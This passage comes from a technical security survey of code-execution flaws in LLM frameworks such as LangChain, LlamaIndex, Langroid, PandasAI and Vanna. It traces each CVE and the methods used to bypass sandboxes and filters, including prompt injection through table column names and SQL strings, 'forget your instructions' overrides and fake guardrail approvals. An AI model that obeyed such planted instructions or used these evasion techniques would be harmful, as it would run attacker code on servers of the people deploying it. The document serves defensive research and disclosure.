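| July 3, 2023 | CVE-2023-36258 (PALChain) | LangChain before 0.0.247 (0.0.236 in some records) | AST filter, then a move to experimental | `__import__` |
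| July 6, 2023 | CVE-2023-36188 (PALChain) | LangChain before 0.0.236 (0.0.247 in some records) | As for CVE-2023-36258 | `__import__` |
| August 5, 2023 | CVE-2023-36095 (PALChain) | LangChain before 0.0.236 | AST filter | `__import__` |
| September 1, 2023 | CVE-2023-39631 (numexpr, used by LLMMathChain) | numexpr before 2.8.5; LangChain before 0.0.308 | numexpr rejects certain characters | Still a blocklist |
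| October 9, 2023 | CVE-2023-44467 (PALChain) | Experimental through 0.0.14; LangChain before 0.0.306 | `__import__` added to the blocklist | Dunder attributes |
| February 26, 2024 | CVE-2024-27444 (PALChain) | Experimental before 0.0.52; LangChain before 0.1.8 | Blocklist for attributes | Functions on neither list, such as `open` |
| June 16, 2024 | CVE-2024-38459 (REPL access) | Experimental before 0.0.61 | Opt-in setting | Filter unchanged |
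| September 19, 2024 | CVE-2024-46946 (LLMSymbolicMathChain) | Experimental 0.1.17 through 0.3.0 | No fixed version listed | `sympify` uses `eval` |

### Present status

LLMMathChain is still available in `langchain_classic`, a package for older components. LangChain deprecated the chain in version 0.2.13 and plans to remove it in 2.0.0. LangChain's page *LLMMathChain* advises developers to build an agent with a calculator tool instead. The sample calculator also uses numexpr and supplies only the constants pi and e as named values. When asked to divide 551,368 by 82, the model sends the tool that expression and gets back 6724. Anyone who copies the sample relies on numexpr's character filter and needs numexpr 2.8.5 or later.

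PALChain has no complete fix. LangChain's reference page *pal_chain* describes the chain as vulnerable to arbitrary code execution and links to the original 2023 bug report. The security notice in the source code tells developers not to use PALChain on untrusted input. Further repairs are unlikely, because LangChain's *Python REPL integration* warns that `langchain_experimental` is no longer maintained. An application that still offers PALChain to the public needs to either drop it or run it in isolation, outside the host process.

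LLMSymbolicMathChain belongs to the same unmaintained package. Positive Technologies knew of no release with a fix when it last revised *PT-2024-32293* (2024) in July 2025. The flaw entered the Python community's advisory database only on June 29, 2026, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-374* (2026). A scanner that relied only on that database would have missed the flaw for 21 months.

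## Tools that answer questions about tables: LangChain agents, PandasQueryEngine and Langroid

LLMMathChain needed only arithmetic, so LangChain could replace Python with a much smaller language. Tools that answer questions about tables also have to select, sort and group data. For this, LangChain, LlamaIndex and Langroid (another Python framework for LLM applications) have the model write pandas code, which they run with `eval` or `exec`. Researchers have run arbitrary code through all three.

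### From a question to a pandas expression

LlamaIndex's guide to `PandasQueryEngine` uses a small table of cities. Toronto has 2,930,000 people, Tokyo 13,960,000 and Berlin 3,645,000. A user asks which city has the highest population. LlamaIndex then sends the model a prompt with the table's name (`df`), its column names and first rows, some instructions and the question. One instruction is that the last line must be an expression that `eval` can run, and another is to print nothing else. The model replies:

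```python
df['city'][df['population'].idxmax()]   # gives 'Tokyo'
```

`idxmax` finds the row with the largest population, and the rest of the expression looks up the city in that row. LlamaIndex evaluates the expression and returns "Tokyo". If the developer wants a full sentence, LlamaIndex can call the model a second time to write one.

The model doesn't need the whole table in its prompt. In a LangChain example, a user asks the dataframe agent how many rows are in a table of Titanic passengers. The prompt contains only the first five rows, but the model writes `df.shape[0]` and pandas returns 891.

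Pandas code is harder to restrict than arithmetic. A calculator can reject square brackets and still do sums, but pandas code needs them even to look up Tokyo. Pandas can also download files, write to disk and call functions passed to it as arguments, so a filter has to detect harmful uses of a library the tool needs.

### LangChain's agents and CVE-2023-39659

LangChain offers the same design for several kinds of table. Its CSV agent loads a file into a dataframe and creates a pandas agent for it, according to LangChain's API reference. Its Spark agent works with tables in Apache Spark, a system for processing data across many machines. According to LangChain's source code, the Spark agent gives the model only the first row. Both agents pass the model's code to `PythonAstREPLTool`, whose `sanitize_input` function only tidies up formatting.

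In July 2023 the GitHub user Lyutoon reported in *Prompt injection which leads to arbitrary code execution* that this tool would run any code. Lyutoon asked the pandas and Spark agents for the "final result" of a Python expression that ran a shell command. Both agents ran it and listed the files in the current directory, and the pandas agent then told the user that the command had succeeded. The table was an ordinary CSV file that played no part in the attack. Lyutoon blamed the lack of any check on the code and suggested adding a sanitizer in front of the tool.

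The flaw became public as CVE-2023-39659 on August 15, 2023, with a severity score of 9.8. OSV's *CVE-2023-39659* (2023) lists LangChain versions up to and including 0.0.232, the release Lyutoon tested, as affected. GitLab's *CVE-2023-39659* (2023) instead lists every version before 0.0.325.

In version 0.0.325, LangChain deprecated the agents in its main package and moved them to `langchain_experimental` instead of repairing the tool. The reason given in the commit message, *Deprecate PythonRepl tools and Pandas/Xorbits/Spark DataFrame/Python/CSV agents*, is that the agents rely on a Python REPL and are safe only with appropriate sandboxing. LangChain had explained in a blog post that it was moving the components that had raised CVEs into the new package to separate use cases with security concerns from the rest.

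In 2024, Include Security reviewed the agent for Consumer Reports, which had been trying it on its own product ratings. The published attack for this CVE still worked on the latest LangChain code. LangChain's contributors had discussed restricted forms of Python, containers and WebAssembly, a format for running programs with limited access to the machine. A bot closed three of these discussions before anyone settled on a solution. After the review, Consumer Reports began experimenting with alternatives to a Python interpreter.

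Yurtsev's opt-in setting, `allow_dangerous_code`, also covers the Spark agent and one built on Xorbits, another library for tables. LangChain still doesn't inspect the generated code, so CVE-2023-39659 has no complete fix.

### Langflow turned the setting on for everyone

LangChain's opt-in relies on the person who sets it understanding the application and its users. Langflow, a tool for building LLM applications out of connected components, set the opt-in on its users' behalf. A user can build a chatbot for a spreadsheet by connecting a chat input to a component called CSV Agent, and that component to a chat output.

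According to OSV's *GHSA-3645-fxcv-hqr4* (2026), Langflow's CSV Agent always set LangChain's `allow_dangerous_code` option to `True`. Langflow had no interface setting or environment variable to change this. Someone could build and publish a chatbot without seeing LangChain's warning, and anyone who could send it a message might be able to run code on the server.

In the demonstration, the attacker's message was written in the format that the agent uses to request a tool, with the name of the Python tool on one line and the code on the next. The model only had to repeat the message for the agent to run the code, which created a file on the server.

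The flaw, CVE-2026-27966, has been public since February 26, 2026, and has a score of 9.8. *CVE-2026-27966 Detail*, in the US National Vulnerability Database, lists versions before 1.8.0 as affected. OSV includes the 1.8.0 release candidates among the affected versions, so administrators need the final release.

The advisory recommended that Langflow turn the setting off by default or remove it, so that LangChain would no longer include the REPL. In LangChain's current source code, however, either change prevents the agent from starting. The agent always includes the REPL because it uses it to read the table. Langflow could make the whole component optional, but it could not remove the REPL and still have a working CSV agent.

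### PandasQueryEngine and safe_eval

LlamaIndex had the same flaw as LangChain. CVE-2023-39662, also published on August 15, 2023 and also scored 9.8, covers arbitrary code execution through `PandasQueryEngine`. The security company Snyk credits Lyutoon with this discovery too. Snyk's *Arbitrary Code Execution Affecting llama-index package, versions [,0.9.5)* (2023) includes two prompts against the table of cities. The first asks for the result of a harmful expression and, according to a note in the script, will fail. The second also tells the model to forget its earlier instructions and should create a file on the server.

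Snyk gives 0.9.5 as the fixed version, but GitLab's *CVE-2023-39662* (2023) gives 0.9.14. GitLab links to two code changes, so LlamaIndex may have fixed the flaw in stages. Neither version is safe now, because researchers later bypassed the fix.

In its fix, LlamaIndex replaced direct calls to `eval` and `exec` with its own functions, `safe_eval` and `safe_exec`, which inspect the model's code and then run it with a limited set of names. According to an older version of LlamaIndex's guide, the engine had measures to "prevent arbitrary code execution", including a ban on private and dunder methods. Private names in Python begin with an underscore by convention, and dunder names begin with two, so a check for underscores can catch both.

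#### Two bypasses in April 2024

The first bypass, CVE-2024-3098, became public on April 10, 2024. OSV's *CVE-2024-3098* (2024) scores it 9.8 and describes it as a bypass of the fix for CVE-2023-39662. According to NVD's *CVE-2024-3098 Detail* (2024), insufficient validation in `safe_eval` let code get around the method restrictions, and a demonstration created a file. Neither record specifies which code got through.

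The second, CVE-2024-3271, followed within a week. NVD's *CVE-2024-3271 Detail* describes how an attacker could pass the underscore check with code that contained no underscores and still run operating-system commands. Miggo's *CVE-2024-3271* attributes this to the builtins that `safe_eval` permitted, such as `getattr`. This function looks up an attribute whose name it receives as a string:

```python
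"tea".upper()               # gives 'TEA'
getattr("tea", "upper")()   # gives 'TEA'
```

The two lines do the same thing, but the second passes "upper" as a string, so a check of only the names in a program's AST misses it. The patch removed `getattr` and the related function `hasattr` from the permitted builtins.

Snyk's *Command Injection Affecting llama-index package, versions [,0.10.24)* (2024) has a different demonstration, in which the model writes an ordinary import statement. The statement also contains no underscore, but it doesn't need `getattr`. Miggo's account may therefore cover only part of the flaw. According to all the records, LlamaIndex fixed both bypasses in version 0.10.24.

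#### A permitted function that can run code

*Safe_eval and safe_exec allows for arbitrary code execution* (2024), published on August 30 by the AI security company HiddenLayer, describes a problem that did not depend on a mistake in the underscore check. It examines version 0.10.29 and later, where the engine is part of the `llama-index-experimental` package. LlamaIndex allowed imports from only nine libraries. Three of them (`math`, `time` and `datetime`) come with Python, and the other six, including pandas, are separate libraries with many functions.

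The pandas function `read_pickle` loads Python objects saved in Python's pickle format. Loading them can involve calling functions that the file specifies, so a malicious pickle file can run any code as it loads. `read_pickle` also accepts a web address, which means the attacker doesn't need to put the file on the server first.

The code is a single call to `read_pickle`, which `safe_eval` allows because the function comes from a permitted library and its name doesn't start with an underscore, which would mark it as private. The harmful code is inside the file, which LlamaIndex never inspects. HiddenLayer also points out that `read_csv` can read files, and `to_csv` can write them, anywhere the application has access. Blocking `read_pickle` would leave those two functions available, and a tool for tables has good reasons to offer both.

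The restrictions could still hinder legitimate work. In a GitHub discussion, a user reported that the filter interfered when they wanted the engine to draw charts with Seaborn, although Seaborn is one of the nine permitted libraries.

HiddenLayer also describes how an attacker could deliver the attack through a table. The attacker publishes a dataframe in which one column name is an instruction to the model to ignore the user's question and return a particular line of code. When someone else loads the dataframe and asks an ordinary question, LlamaIndex copies the column names into the prompt. If the model follows the instruction, `safe_eval` runs the line.

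HiddenLayer traced this route through LlamaIndex's code but did not report how often a model followed such an instruction. The advisory's score is 7.8, lower than the 9.8 of the earlier flaws, partly because someone has to load the malicious table.

A developer can reduce this risk by keeping the table's contents away from the model that writes the code. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) considers such a design for an assistant that queries databases. The model writes a program from the user's question, and only the program handles the data, so text planted in the database can't influence the model. A user can still type an attack directly. The model also can't see the results to check whether they answer the question. For `PandasQueryEngine`, the developer would also have to supply trusted column names, since the model can't write `df['population']`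 without knowing the column's name.

LlamaIndex replied to HiddenLayer on the day of the report that its security policy excludes experimental code from CVEs, and HiddenLayer lists no fixed version. In its guide, LlamaIndex no longer promises to prevent arbitrary code execution. It now warns that the tool can allow such execution on the machine running it, and advises against production use without heavy sandboxing or virtual machines. LlamaIndex gives the same warning in *Polars Query Engine*, its guide to a similar tool for Polars, another library for tables.

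### Langroid's TableChatAgent

Langroid's `TableChatAgent` answers questions about tables by giving the model a tool called `pandas_eval`. The model writes an expression, and Langroid evaluates it. OSV's *CVE-2025-46724* (May 20, 2025) describes the risk of code injection when the tool receives untrusted input, for example in a public chatbot. Langroid versions before 0.53.15 are affected.

The demonstration in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-381* (2026), which scores the flaw 9.8, asked the agent to evaluate a supposed pandas expression. The expression did start with pandas, but it went through the library's internal modules to reach the operating system. This is possible because a Python module usually exposes whatever it has imported for its own use. The standard `statistics` module, for instance, imports `math`:

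```python
import statistics
statistics.math.sqrt(9)   # gives 3.0
```

The second line uses the `math` module without importing it. Pandas handles files, so its internal modules import more powerful tools than `math`. A filter that allows every expression starting with the library's name would allow access to all of these tools.

Langroid 0.53.15 added a filter that, according to OSV, deals with "the most common attack vectors" by default. The project also added warnings to its documentation. The filter permits only certain dataframe methods, whereas LlamaIndex permits all of pandas.

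#### The check that returned False

Researchers bypassed the filter within nine months. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25481* (2026), dated February 2, lists Langroid versions through 0.59.31 as affected and gives a severity score of 9.6. NVD's *CVE-2026-25481 Detail* gives 9.4 under a newer version of the scoring system.

Two weaknesses combined to cause the flaw. The first was in a validation helper named `_literal_ok`. A literal is a value written out directly, such as `3` or `"tea"`, and the name suggests that the helper checks whether an argument is one. When it found something invalid, it returned `False`. It should have raised an error called `UnsafeCommandError`, which would have stopped the evaluation. The code that called the helper evidently ignored the `False`. The same mistake in miniature looks like this:

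```python
def is_number(text):
    return text.isdigit()    # True or False

def check(text):
    is_number(text)          # the result goes unused
    return "accepted"

check("hello")               # gives 'accepted'
```

`is_number` correctly finds that "hello" is not a number, but `check` accepts it anyway. If `is_number` had raised an error, `check` would have stopped before its last line.

The second weakness was that the filter did not restrict dangerous dunder attributes. An attacker could follow them from the dataframe to Python's builtins, including `eval`.

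The attacker still needed something to call `eval`, and pandas has methods that do this. Its grouping method accepts a function and applies it to each row's label. In normal use, that allows a program to group rows by some property of their names:

```python
import pandas as pd
df = pd.DataFrame({"price": [3, 2, 1]}, index=["tea", "rice", "milk"])
df.groupby(by=len).size()   # one label of 3 letters, two of 4
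```

Here pandas calls `len` on "tea", "rice" and "milk". The attack in GitLab's entry used other methods to turn the attacker's text into row labels, then supplied `eval` instead of `len`, so pandas ran the label as code. Until then, the harmful program was only a string, and every method in the expression was on Langroid's allowlist. A working literal check would have rejected the function argument. Langroid fixed the flaw in version 0.59.32.

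#### A third flaw in July 2026

A developer can also set `full_eval=True` on the agent. GitLab's *CVE-2026-54769* (2026), dated July 6, describes a flaw in this mode and gives it the maximum score of 10. The demonstration in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2581* (2026) calls `__import__` directly, without disguising it, so the setting apparently bypasses the filter on expressions.

Langroid tried to restrict the code by another method. `eval` accepts two dictionaries of names, one for global variables and one for local variables, and Langroid left the second empty. As in LangChain's REPL tool, Python adds the builtins to the first anyway:

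```python
eval("len('tea')", {}, {})                      # gives 3
eval("len('tea')", {"__builtins__": {}}, {})    # raises NameError
```

The first line works even though both dictionaries are empty. The second fails because it replaces the builtins with nothing, so Python can't find `len`. Langroid had not replaced the builtins, so the model's code could use `__import__` and every other builtin. Even the second form would not be safe on its own, since code can still reach the builtins through dunder attributes.

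According to OSV, Langroid's `VectorStore`, a component for searching stored documents, has the same mistake, so an audit limited to `TableChatAgent` would have missed it. GitLab and OSV both list 0.65.2 as the fixed version, so a developer who uses `full_eval` and upgraded to 0.59.32 in February has to upgrade again.

### What the three projects chose to check

Where sources disagree about a fixed version, the table gives both.

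| Public since | Tool | Flaw | Fixed version | What went unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 15, 2023 | LangChain's agents | CVE-2023-39659 | 0.0.325 listed, but LangChain only moved the code | All generated code |
| August 15, 2023 | `PandasQueryEngine` | CVE-2023-39662 | 0.9.5 or 0.9.14 | All generated code |
| April 10, 2024 | `PandasQueryEngine` | CVE-2024-3098 | 0.10.24 | Not explained in the records |
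| April 16, 2024 | `PandasQueryEngine` | CVE-2024-3271 | 0.10.24 | Harmful code without underscores |
| August 30, 2024 | `PandasQueryEngine` | HiddenLayer's finding (no CVE) | None listed | Files loaded by permitted functions |
| May 20, 2025 | `TableChatAgent` | CVE-2025-46724 | 0.53.15 | Modules inside pandas |
| February 2, 2026 | `TableChatAgent` | CVE-2026-25481 | 0.59.32 | Function arguments and dunder attributes |
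| February 26, 2026 | Langflow's CSV Agent | CVE-2026-27966 | 1.8.0 | All generated code |
| July 6, 2026 | `TableChatAgent` | CVE-2026-54769 | 0.65.2 | Builtins, when `full_eval` is on |

LangChain checks whether the developer has accepted the risk. This doesn't protect against a malicious user, but it leaves developers little reason to believe that the code is safe. The approach fails when one person accepts the risk and someone else bears it, as happened with Langflow.

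LlamaIndex checks names and imports. This stops the simplest attacks but leaves all of pandas available, including `read_pickle`. That function worked as its developers intended. LlamaIndex could block it, but someone would still have to review the rest of pandas, and the five other large libraries on the list, for functions with similar effects.

Langroid's default filter is the strictest of the three because it also limits which dataframe methods the model can call and what arguments it can pass to them. The February 2026 bypass relied on programming errors, which a patch can fix without removing anything users need. Allowing only a short list of methods with strictly literal arguments is probably the most defensible of these designs, but it rules out many legitimate questions, including any that need a custom function. Developers can turn on `full_eval` to answer those questions, but doing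 so disables the filter.

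## Tools that write analysis and chart scripts: PandasAI and Vanna.AI

One pandas expression is enough to find the city with the most people, but a chart usually takes a whole script. For a table of countries and their revenue, a model might write:

```python
import matplotlib.pyplot as plt
top = df.nlargest(3, "revenue")
plt.bar(top["country"], top["revenue"])
plt.savefig("chart.png")
```

The script imports a library, sets a variable, calls several functions and saves a file. A tool has to permit all of these actions to draw a chart. Langroid's filter could limit expressions to a short list of dataframe methods, but a filter that strict would reject this script at its first line.

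PandasAI and Vanna.AI run model-generated analysis and chart scripts with `exec`. PandasAI tried for about two years to filter the scripts, then removed the filter. Vanna.AI ran them without any effective check.

### PandasAI's template and its first sandbox

PandasAI wraps each question in a long prompt template that includes part of the table. According to its package description, it sends a few sample rows, after replacing sensitive values with random ones and shuffling the rest. A developer can turn on `enforce_privacy` to send only the column names. This setting is meant to protect privacy, but it also reduces how much text from a hostile table can reach the model. Shuffling probably helps less, because an instruction planted in a cell still reaches the model intact.

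The script the model returned then had to pass what Liu and colleagues call a custom sandbox, which restricted the script's keywords, functions and execution environment. This sandbox was an in-process filter, so a script that got past it ran inside the application. Liu and colleagues still credit PandasAI's developers with good security awareness, since most of the frameworks they studied checked nothing.

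Researchers tested PandasAI versions 0.8.0 and 0.8.1 and found three flaws. CVE-2023-39660 and CVE-2023-39661 are sandbox bypasses that lead to RCE, and both have a CVSS score of 9.8. CVE-2023-40976 lets an attacker read and write files. The sandbox permitted file access, so the attacker only had to get the model to write ordinary file-handling code. The developers may have allowed this because PandasAI needs to write files to save charts.

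Liu and colleagues tried to exploit the RCE flaws with three prompts, each asking PandasAI to return code that would list the files in the current directory.

| Told the model to ignore the template | Code written to evade the sandbox | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | PandasAI printed the table |
| Yes | No | No response |
| Yes | Yes | PandasAI listed the files |

The first attempt was a prompt for code that would reach the operating system through dunder attributes, much as in the PALChain bypass, but the model apparently never wrote that code. The second attempt overrode the template and requested a plain call to `__import__`. The third kept the override and requested the dunder-attribute code again.

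The failed and successful overrides differed only in the code they requested, so the sandbox is the most likely reason for the failure. But an empty response doesn't show where the attack stopped, so the model could instead have refused to write the more obvious code. Liu and colleagues show one session of each kind, which shows that the combination can work but not how often.

Pandas-llm, a much smaller library for the same job, also had a sandbox. Liu and colleagues list the library under CVE-2023-42288 and note that the sandbox doesn't work as expected. One of the two attacks they record against it didn't need to override the template.

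### CVE-2024-12366: the filter fails again

PandasAI still used its filter when NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses, examined an internal data-analysis tool built on the library. According to NVIDIA's *How Code Execution Drives Key Risks in Agentic AI Systems*, the main weakness was that a script could reach untrusted libraries through the trusted ones that had imported them, as it could in Langroid's agent before its first filter.

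In one demonstration, NVIDIA replaced the language model with a stand-in that returned the same hostile script for every question, then asked an innocent question about the top five countries by sales. This tests the filter without depending on whether a real model would generate such a script.

The script first changed PandasAI's filter by adding an entry to the list of attributes that generated code could use from NumPy, a numerical library. It could do this because the list was an ordinary Python object that the script could modify. It then used the newly permitted attribute to reach the operating system and start the calculator program. It also encoded the name of the module it needed so that a search of the script's text would not find it.

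The first of these steps is easy to reproduce harmlessly:

```python
permitted = ["mean", "sum"]
exec("permitted.append('sort')")
"sort" in permitted              # gives True
```

A longer list would not have helped here, because the script could edit it.

NVIDIA also describes an attack that passed through a chain of prompts. The application first used a guardrail prompt to check whether a request was on a permitted topic, then extracted a description of the data and a plot type, and then had a model write the code. The attacker's message included text that looked like the guardrail's approval. It also told the code-writing model that the work was done and that it only had to return a finished snippet. The extra model steps added little protection because the attacker could address each of them in the same message.

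According to NVIDIA's timeline, an outside researcher publicly reported an initial issue in PandasAI in April 2023. NVIDIA reported further problems to PandasAI on June 27, 2024, and the maintainers released a first set of mitigations on July 16. In November, the maintainers confirmed that these mitigations blocked NVIDIA's demonstration. Five days later, NVIDIA sent them an updated demonstration that bypassed the mitigations.

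CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates vulnerability disclosure, published the flaw as CVE-2024-12366 on February 11, 2025. Its advisory, *PandasAI interactive prompt function can be exploited to run arbitrary Python code*, covers version 2.4.3 and earlier and describes how NVIDIA bypassed PandasAI's import restrictions, jailbreak protection and allowlists. The filter was still vulnerable despite any changes PandasAI had made since the 2023 reports.

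SinaptikAI, the company behind PandasAI, responded with a security setting that has three levels. "Standard" is the default, "Advanced" is meant for stricter requirements, and "None" turns the protections off. CERT/CC doesn't list a version that fixes the flaw, and tells users to choose a suitable level.

SinaptikAI released two further protections. The Advanced Security Agent uses a language model to check whether the generated code is safe. NVIDIA considers it open to bypasses too. An attacker who can influence the script can probably also influence what the checking model reads. The second protection is a sandbox that runs the script in a container, outside the host process. NVIDIA regards such isolation as the only reliable boundary and filtering as a useful extra.

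### The sandbox is off by default

PandasAI released version 3.0.0 on October 7, 2025, according to Snyk. The container sandbox is optional in this version. To use the sandbox, according to PandasAI's *Privacy & Security*, developers must install a separate package, `pandasai-docker`, and have Docker, a container program, running. They must then create a sandbox, start it and pass it in with the question. Generated code in the sandbox has no network access, limited machine resources and restricted file access.

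PandasAI strongly recommends the sandbox for public applications, untrusted input, production use, sensitive data and systems that serve several customers. That covers most of the ways a company might deploy the library. Someone who copies a basic example gets no sandbox, because the example only creates an agent from a table and asks it a question.

Version 3 also dropped the old filter. YLChen-007, in *Remote Code Execution via Default Insecure exec() in CodeExecutor*, traces what happens when a developer supplies no sandbox. The `sandbox` argument defaults to `None`, PandasAI finds nothing there and falls through to a plain `exec`. In miniature:

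```python
def run(code, sandbox=None):
    if sandbox:
        return sandbox.execute(code)
    exec(code)

run("print('hello')")   # prints hello in the host process
```

PandasAI puts pandas, NumPy and a plotting library in the script's namespace. Python adds all the builtins, as in Langroid's `full_eval` mode, so the script can import anything. Eric-b (2026) also reports in *Sinaptik AI PandasAI >= 3.0.0 Code Injection (CWE-94)* that PandasAI removed its AST checks as it moved towards the Docker sandbox, but never made that sandbox the default.

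YLChen-007's demonstration ran against a server written to reproduce this path, and the attacker's message was itself Python code. It confirms that `exec` will run a hostile script, but it is weak evidence of how easily an attacker could get a current model to write one.

The result is CVE-2026-4998, which became public on March 28, 2026. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4998* (2026) lists versions up to 3.0.0 as affected, gives a score of 7.3 (5.5 under the newer scoring system) and notes that the vendor did not respond. YLChen-007's advisory names no patched version. The missing filter had no CVE of its own for nearly six months after the release, and about three months in, Snyk still showed no known security issues for version 3.0.0.

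This makes upgrading from version 2 risky, and the risk is easy to overlook. Version 2.4.3 has a filter that skilled attackers can bypass, but if a developer installs 3.0.0 and changes nothing else, even the simplest import statement will run. Given the filter's record, removing it was defensible, but only for developers who turn on the sandbox that was supposed to replace it.

### Vanna: from a question to a chart

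Vanna.AI is a Python library that turns questions into SQL database queries. It can also chart the results with Plotly, a charting library, and it had the model write the Plotly code. Researchers at the security company JFrog, who had expected problems in the SQL, found a more serious one in this charting feature.

JFrog's *When Prompts Go Rogue* (2024) follows a question through Vanna's `ask` function:

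1. `ask` puts the question into a prompt that requests a SQL query, and the model returns one.
2. Vanna runs the query and stores the result in a dataframe named `df`.
3. If the `visualize` option is on, as it is by default, Vanna builds a second prompt. This contains the question, the SQL query, and the names and types of the columns in `df`, followed by a request for Plotly code and nothing else.
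4. Vanna extracts the code from the model's reply and passes it through a function named `_sanitize_plotly_code`.
5. A function named `get_plotly_figure` runs the code with `exec` and looks for a variable called `fig`, which should hold the chart.

A user could therefore trigger a second model call and an `exec` without asking for a chart. The function in step 4 did not stop JFrog's attack, despite its name.

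The attacker's text can enter the second prompt as part of the question or the query. Vanna put both in the system message, which models prioritize. The developers' request for chart code came afterwards, in the user message.

The SQL step accidentally hindered the attack. JFrog first asked Vanna to forget its instructions and laugh. The model did so, but Vanna sent its reply to the database as a query, which failed with a syntax error. To get past this step, the attacker's text had to make the model produce valid SQL.

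SQL can return a fixed piece of text without looking at any table:

```sql
SELECT 'hello'   -- returns the word hello
```

JFrog asked for a query of this form in which the quoted text was an instruction. The database treated the text as a harmless string, but Vanna then copied the query into the second prompt, where the model interpreted the text as an instruction. Giving Vanna a read-only database account, though sensible for other reasons, would not have blocked this query, because the query changes nothing in the database.

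JFrog instructed the model to start every reply with a certain line of Python, a smaller change than Liu and colleagues requested from PandasAI. The model could still write the requested chart code below that line, so JFrog didn't need an elaborate prompt to override the template. The line listed the files in the current directory. It used Python's `os` module without importing it, presumably because Vanna had given `exec` all the global names in its own source file, including any modules imported there.

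### One flaw, two CVEs and a hardening guide

JFrog's finding became public as CVE-2024-5565 on May 31, 2024. Tong Liu, first author of the study by Liu and colleagues, found the same flaw independently and reported it through Huntr, a site that pays for vulnerability reports. That report became CVE-2024-5826 on June 27. Liu also reported the flaws in LangChain's agents and `PandasQueryEngine`, under the name Lyutoon.

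INCIBE's *CVE-2024-5565* (2024) and *CVE-2024-5826* (2024) describe the same path through `ask`. The first emphasises the `visualize` default and has a severity score of 8.1, while the second names the lack of a sandbox around `exec` as the root cause and has a score of 9.8.

Vanna's maintainer responded with a *Hardening Guide*, which explains that the default settings are for getting a personal assistant or prototype running quickly and lists what to change before giving other people access. For example, the starter web pages have no login, so developers have to add one. For charts, developers can either run the generated code in a sandbox or replace `generate_plotly_code` with a function that returns an empty string, in which case Vanna draws a standard chart using fixed rules.

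The empty string is the better choice for most public applications. It takes a few lines of code, and the model no longer writes any Python for the chart, but users can't ask for a particular kind of chart. Turning off `visualize` also skips the dangerous step in `ask`, but it may not protect Vanna's built-in web application, which, according to the guide, calls the SQL and chart functions one by one.

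Neither measure was on by default, so an application remained vulnerable until its developer followed the guide. Snyk's *Code Injection Affecting vanna package, versions [0,]* (2024) lists no fixed version. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-562* (2026) records that the Python community's advisory database added the flaw only on June 29, 2026, two years after Liu's report became public.

### Vanna 2.0 and the code it kept

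Vanna's developers rewrote the library for version 2.0.0, dated November 19, 2025 (*Vanna 2.0.0*, 2025). They replaced the `ask` function with an agent that has separate tools, and developers who use the library choose which tools to register. The example in *Vanna 2.0* registers only the tool that runs SQL.

The new chart tool seems to remove the original flaw. According to *Built-in Tools*, it takes the name of a data file, a type of chart, optional columns for the two axes and a title. A model that wants a bar chart would supply something like this:

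```python
{"filename": "sales.csv", "chart_type": "bar",
 "x_column": "country", "y_column": "revenue"}
```

These are values for an existing function, and the tool has no argument for Python code. The evidence for this is weak, however, because the page carries a notice that a language model generated it as placeholder text and that it may be inaccurate.

Other tools on the same page can reintroduce the danger. One writes files, another runs Python files and a third installs Python packages. The page describes the tool that runs Python files as sandboxed, but also advises caution and suggests limiting it to administrators. If a developer registers the first two together, the model can write and run a script, and safety then depends on the sandbox.

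The old chart code is also still in the package. Goku (2026) reported in *vanna.ai vanna 2.0.2 Remote command execution* that an injected prompt could still place Python statements in the Plotly code that `exec` runs. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4511*, published on March 21, 2026, locates the `exec` in Vanna's `legacy` folder, lists versions up to 2.0.2 as affected and notes that the vendor did not respond.

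An upgraded application may still be exposed, depending on how its developer migrated it. Vanna's *Migration Guide* describes an adapter that wraps an existing object from version 0.x for use with the new agent. The adapter gives the agent tools for running SQL and for searching and saving past questions, but not for generating charts, so the agent probably can't reach the old `exec` this way. An application that still calls the old `ask` function can reach it, even though a scan of its installed packages would show version 2.

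The developers are unlikely to fix this. They archived Vanna's code repository on March 29, 2026, eight days after the new CVE appeared, making it read-only. Anyone still using the old chart function has to apply the empty-string change themselves or isolate the code.

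## Tool arguments passed to eval: calculators and search filters

The chart tool in Vanna 2.0 seems safer than the old one because the model supplies a file name and a chart type instead of Python. This arrangement, known as tool calling, protects the server only if the function treats its arguments, the values from the model, as data. Some functions insert an argument into a string and pass the string to `eval`, so an application can be open to RCE even if none of its features require the model to write code.

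### The LoLLMs calculator

The `calculate` function in LoLLMs takes one argument, `expression`, which should contain something like `sqrt(16) + 1`. Reiner traced this argument to a call to `eval` with two restrictions. LoLLMs replaced Python's builtins with `None`, and it supplied only the names in Python's `math` module, leaving out those that start with two underscores. A close imitation behaves like this:

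```python
import math
names = {k: v for k, v in vars(math).items() if not k.startswith("__")}
limits = {"__builtins__": None}
eval("sqrt(16) + 1", limits, names)      # gives 5.0
eval("'tea'.__class__", limits, names)   # gives the class str
```

The second expression gets past both restrictions because Python can evaluate it without looking up any name. It reads an attribute of a value, "tea", that is written in the expression. LoLLMs checked for double underscores in the list of names it supplied, but not in the expression itself.

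Reiner's attack also started from a value written in the expression. It followed double-underscore attributes to the class that Python uses to load its built-in modules, loaded `os` through that class, and ran a command on the server. LoLLMs could have rejected double underscores in the expression, as numexpr now does.

When an expression failed, `calculate` returned Python's error message as its result. LoLLMs passes results back to the model, so an attacker might have learned from the model's answer why an attempt had failed.

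The flaw was published as CVE-2024-6982 in March 2025, five months after Reiner described it. OpenCVE's *Remote Code Execution in Calculate Function in parisneo/lollms* (2025) lists version 9.8 as affected and 9.10 as fixed. Kodem's *CVE-2024-6982* gives 11.0.0 as the first fixed version of the Python package, so 11.0.0 is the safer minimum. The severity score of 8.4 is calculated for an attacker with local access, although Reiner attacked the server through a chat prompt.

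Aftersnows, a researcher at the 360 Vulnerability Research Institute, found that the calculator in Composio, a collection of ready-made tools for agents, passed the model's argument to `eval` without restrictions and converted the result to text. According to GCVE's *Composio Eval Injection Vulnerability* (2025), this flaw is CVE-2024-8953 and version 0.5.43 fixes it. Griptape, a Python framework for LLM workflows, also had a vulnerable calculator (CVE-2024-25835). This is probably the flaw that Snyk's *Remote Code Execution (RCE) Affecting griptape package, versions [,0.18.0)* (2023) lists as fixed in 0.18.0.

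### How a city name became code

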